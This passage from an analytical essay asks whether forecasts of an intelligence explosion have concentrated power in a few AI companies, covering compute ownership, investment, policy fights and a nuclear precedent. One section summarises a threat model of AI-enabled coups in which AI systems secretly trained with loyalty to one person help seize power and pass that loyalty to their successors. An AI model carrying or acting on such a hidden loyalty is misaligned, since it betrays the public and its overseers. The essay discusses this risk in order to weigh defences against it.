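An experiment could keep the technical evidence the same and vary only the story. Researchers could show professional investors METR's measurements of AI progress, then give half of them, chosen at random, an argument that the progress will feed on itself. The other half would read an equally long account of AI as a normal technology. Each investor would then divide real money between AI companies and other assets. If the share in AI typically varies by 25 percentage points from one investor to another, a common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each half to detect a difference of 5 points:

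16 × (25 / 5)² = 400

With that many, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Researchers could also vary the technical evidence to find out whether investors respond more to the measurements or to the story.

To test the effect on policy, a campaign group or an industry lobby could brief legislators in a random order. Researchers would then compare the questions, amendments and votes of members already briefed with those of members still waiting. The comparison would probably understate the effect because legislators talk to one another, but it would be much better evidence than a list of speeches.

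For markets, researchers could repeat Andrews and Farboodi's study using dates when a prominent warning or promise appeared without new technical results. Book releases would work best, because publishers set the dates months ahead. Essays by Altman or Amodei would work less well, because both men can time them to benefit their companies. Finding enough dates would be difficult, since Andrews and Farboodi had 30 and still got uncertain results over the longer period, and very few books about superintelligence have attracted investors' attention.

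## Whether the story concentrates technological power

Even if predictions of an intelligence explosion raised total investment very little, they could concentrate power by persuading people to give more of their money, talent and trust to the same few companies. Power over AI is certainly concentrated in late 2026, but it is much less clear that the predictions are the reason.

### What a few companies hold

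By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the computing power in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

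The share of the two leading labs may grow quickly. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% now, and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. After n years their share is

20% × (4/3)^n

which is about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Anthropic has even agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year in a deal that includes part of a second one.

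The money comes from a small group too. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Anthropic's share sale grew after trading began because its banks used an option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83, for a total of $93.5 billion. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

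Relatively few people have experience training frontier models (Fortune, 2026), and companies pay them heavily. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. But new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia, according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

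Anyone can pay to use most of the leading companies' released models, but the companies decide who may use the unreleased ones. Outsiders are also learning less about how developers build their models. The United Nations University reports that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers out of 100, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University.

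### The winner-takes-all argument

Critics of the industry think the story makes the concentration of technological power look necessary. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, makes this argument most fully. The institute is a research group that opposes the dominance of the big technology companies. According to the report, when people believe that AGI is close and can solve almost any problem, almost any sacrifice to get it seems justified, and they expect that if one company or country holds back, another will get there first. Governments therefore help their leading companies instead of restraining them, and the money and data centres that follow strengthen those companies.

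AI Now Institute's chapter *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. The chapter also objects that this way of thinking makes AI specialists the experts on everything, so that nurses have less say in how hospitals use AI.

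O'Sullivan adds that a prophecy can fulfil itself by drawing resources away from other kinds of AI research. Governments repeat the story too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all of them present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think such promises make it hard for governments to change course, because they then need returns on their investments.

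The claim that the first to succeed wins everything is stronger than Good's claim that there will be an explosion. We can test the stronger claim with the equation dI/dt = I^p from the first section. Suppose two developers follow the same curve, with one 0.1 time units behind the other. The table gives the leader's ability divided by the follower's.

| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
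| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 11 |

The same delay matters less and less when p is below 1 and makes a constant difference when p is exactly 1. A small head start becomes overwhelming only when p is above 1. Even then, it concentrates power only if the follower cannot copy the leader and the leader can turn its ability into power before anyone stops it.

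Competitors have been able to copy the leader fairly easily so far. The leading American companies were at most two months apart in 2025, according to the scorecard for *AI 2027*. Researchers change employers and take their knowledge with them. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so latecomers can soon afford what only the leader had. Fully automated research and secrecy about methods could make the lead last longer.

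AI Now's critique does not depend on whether the winner-takes-all argument is sound, because a weak argument can still persuade a government. But some of its evidence is less convincing now. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and concludes that the promise of AGI hides the "shallowness" of current models. "Shallowness" is a poor description of systems that have since proved famous conjectures. The chapter also says that companies constantly describe AGI as months or weeks away, but it later quotes a boast that AGI is "as little as two years" away.

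### Would high costs have had the same effect?

AI could have become concentrated even if nobody had heard of an intelligence explosion. Models improve when developers use more computing power, so competitors have to keep buying more. The amount used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which leaves the cost of the computing growing by

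5 / 1.3 ≈ 3.8 times a year

Few companies can afford to keep up. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, cost about $35 billion. A company with many customers can spread such costs over more sales than a small competitor can, and use the revenue to train the next model.

The history of hiring supports this explanation. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift towards top technology companies between 2005 and 2020, mostly before investors took AGI seriously. The pay gap reported in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* has grown fivefold since 2001. Much of the computing power also serves ordinary purposes. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and about half of Google's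 AI computing goes to its cloud business.

International comparison supports the same conclusion. French and German officials described AI in much the same terms as American officials did, but none of the five largest owners of AI computing power is French or German. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which combined great promises for AI with fear of Japan. AI Now cites the initiative's failure as a warning about hype, but the failure also suggests that a story cannot create a dominant AI industry without technology that works.

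Costs are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's founders started the lab because they feared that Google would own AGI, and its product set off the present boom. Expectations will probably matter more from now on. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all except Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's AI computing power, total spending would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion, to keep up their present growth. That would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Investors who fund that expansion will need to believe something far closer to Good's story than those who funded Meta's advertising system did.

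### The warning about AI-enabled coups

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion fear concentration of power more than anything else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought set out this fear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, whereas AI systems that could do their work might not. If AI also automated AI research, one project could gain a large lead while very few people knew about it.

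Davidson and his colleagues describe three dangers. The head of a government or company could openly deploy AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that other people trust, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they design. Or a few people could keep the best tools for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks to themselves. The remedies they propose include testing models for hidden loyalties, forbidding them to help with a coup, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones.

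OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, which worked because the company would have been worth little without them. Staff could also use such a threat to restrain a chief executive, but it would lose its force if AI did most of the research. The power that Anthropic's staff hold through their shares would at least survive automation, though the founders hold much of it.

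This warning starts from the same premise as the case for racing but leads to a different recommendation. Aschenbrenner wanted a single government project to keep AGI safe from Chinese spies. Davidson considers a single secret project the most dangerous arrangement, because whoever controlled it would have no rival. Several projects would reduce this danger but make a reckless race more likely, and nobody has found a way to avoid both problems.

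The warning remains hypothetical, because nobody has attempted such a coup. A coup of this kind would also require AI systems that can replace soldiers and police, or at least control what they do, which is much harder than writing software.

### A case for limits

Campaigners have used the prediction of runaway AI to argue for restrictions on the companies that repeat it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that once AI is as good as people at AI research, its abilities will probably grow beyond human control. He concludes that governments should stop the race, because no company or country would then gain the power it was racing for.

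Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of narrower tools would be protected from that liability. He thinks the caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, which could have built-in security features. His plan to prevent one kind of concentration therefore relies on concentration in chipmaking, and whoever controlled the security features would gain a good deal of power.

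### Testing the explanations

All four explanations fit the bare fact that a few companies dominate AI. They differ in what else should be true.

| Explanation | What it alone predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The story justifies concentration | Companies that promise AGI get more money and lighter rules than equally promising companies that don't | Some officials accept the race argument, but nobody has made a fair comparison of funding |
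| High costs cause it | Concentration begins before the story spreads, and includes companies that don't rely on it | Strong support from hiring and from ownership of chips |
| Automated research will cause it | One lab's lead grows, and its leaders need fewer people | No growing lead in 2025, and people still direct the research |
| The story helps to limit it | Governments adopt binding rules against the leading companies' wishes because they fear runaway AI | Several attempts, few binding rules |

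Companies have cited an AI race to resist regulation. In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material, arguing that China would otherwise gain a decisive advantage. This fits AI Now's account, although companies could benefit from appealing to fear of China even if nobody expected an intelligence explosion.

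California's bill SB 1047 is harder for AI Now to explain. If a model cost over $100 million to train, its developer would have had to take precautions against catastrophes and be able to shut it down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in 2024, although Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction the year before. Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Campaigners had used a danger that the companies' leaders acknowledged to argue for a rule that most of those companies didn't want, but that acknowledgement wasn't enough to make the rule law.

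By 2026 the heads of the labs were themselves asking for limits. Amodei proposed letting a government block his own company's training runs, which would be unlikely if the story served only to keep governments away. His proposals could still favour the leading companies, depending on where the law set the limits. Sanders and Casar cited the same danger in proposing a ban that no lab head supports.

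The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The accompanying code of practice counts loss of control among these risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Act is the best evidence that fear of future AI can lead to binding law, but it restricts what the companies do without making them smaller. The prediction has contributed even less to antitrust action, since companies have mainly cited the danger as a reason to let competitors cooperate.

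On this evidence, costs explain most of the concentration in chips and staff. The story matters more for who controls the laboratories and what governments let them do, and there it has both increased and reduced the concentration of power.

### Secrecy and foresight in nuclear physics

In nuclear physics, too, experts predicted a dangerous technology and then helped build it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he urged colleagues to stop publishing their work on uranium, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Altman reasoned similarly about Google when he proposed his "Manhattan Project for AI".

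The warning helped the physicists get a project but gave them little say over its result. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering public terms of surrender. Officials did not pass the petition on to Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

Congress then gave the Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over bomb material in 1946 and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. From 1954 the commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated it. Critics complained that it was too lenient, and Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957, but most countries accepted full inspection only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Expert foresight and secrecy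 had concentrated control first, and outside checks took decades to develop.

The precedent supports Aguirre's view that governments can control a dangerous technology through its scarce materials. But a bomb always needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI. Physicists could also test their central claim safely in advance, as Enrico Fermi's team did with a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, but nobody knows of a small, safe experiment that would settle whether AI research can set off an intelligence explosion. In 1945 a government held the secrets of the bomb, while companies today hold most of the secrets of AI.

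### Remedies for concentrated authority

Breaking up or taxing a company would reduce its wealth, but people might still have to rely on its own claims about what its models can do. Four other remedies address that reliance more directly.

Governments could give outside evaluators a legal right to publish their findings. A company can now redact an assessment of itself, as Anthropic did with METR's. Under a better rule, a public agency would decide what must stay secret, and the company could only request redactions. International nuclear inspections are a partial model, since inspectors must protect commercial secrets but can report violations to the United Nations Security Council. The main drawback is that more people would learn valuable methods and might leak them. Evaluators would also become authorities, so someone would have to check their work.

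A law could also require companies to disclose what their best internal models can do, including how much research those models perform. Test scores reveal less than training methods, but competitors can still learn from them what is possible, which might encourage them to race. Delaying publication would reduce this problem but make the figures less current. If AI progress is twice as fast as before, a three-month delay makes figures as outdated as a six-month delay used to.

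Public computing capacity would let universities test some of the companies' claims for themselves. State investment in AI supercomputers is growing, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, but the difference in scale is enormous. In 2023 an American government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource. The five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total plan to spend up to

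$828 billion / 365 ≈ $2.3 billion a day

so the whole six-year budget would pay for little more than one day of their investment. That is enough to study smaller models and repeat some safety experiments, but far too little to train a frontier model. Spending enough to compete would add another runner to the race, and it would put a very powerful system in the hands of a government, which is one of the dangers that Davidson and his colleagues describe.

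A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen roughly at random, who hear evidence and recommend what the law should be. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change the following year. An assembly on AI could decide how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster medical progress, a question on which engineers have no special authority. It couldn't estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion any better than the witnesses it heard, so whoever chose the witnesses would have great influence. Politicians can also ignore the result. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them. An assembly would probably also need most of a year, and *AI 2027* now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.
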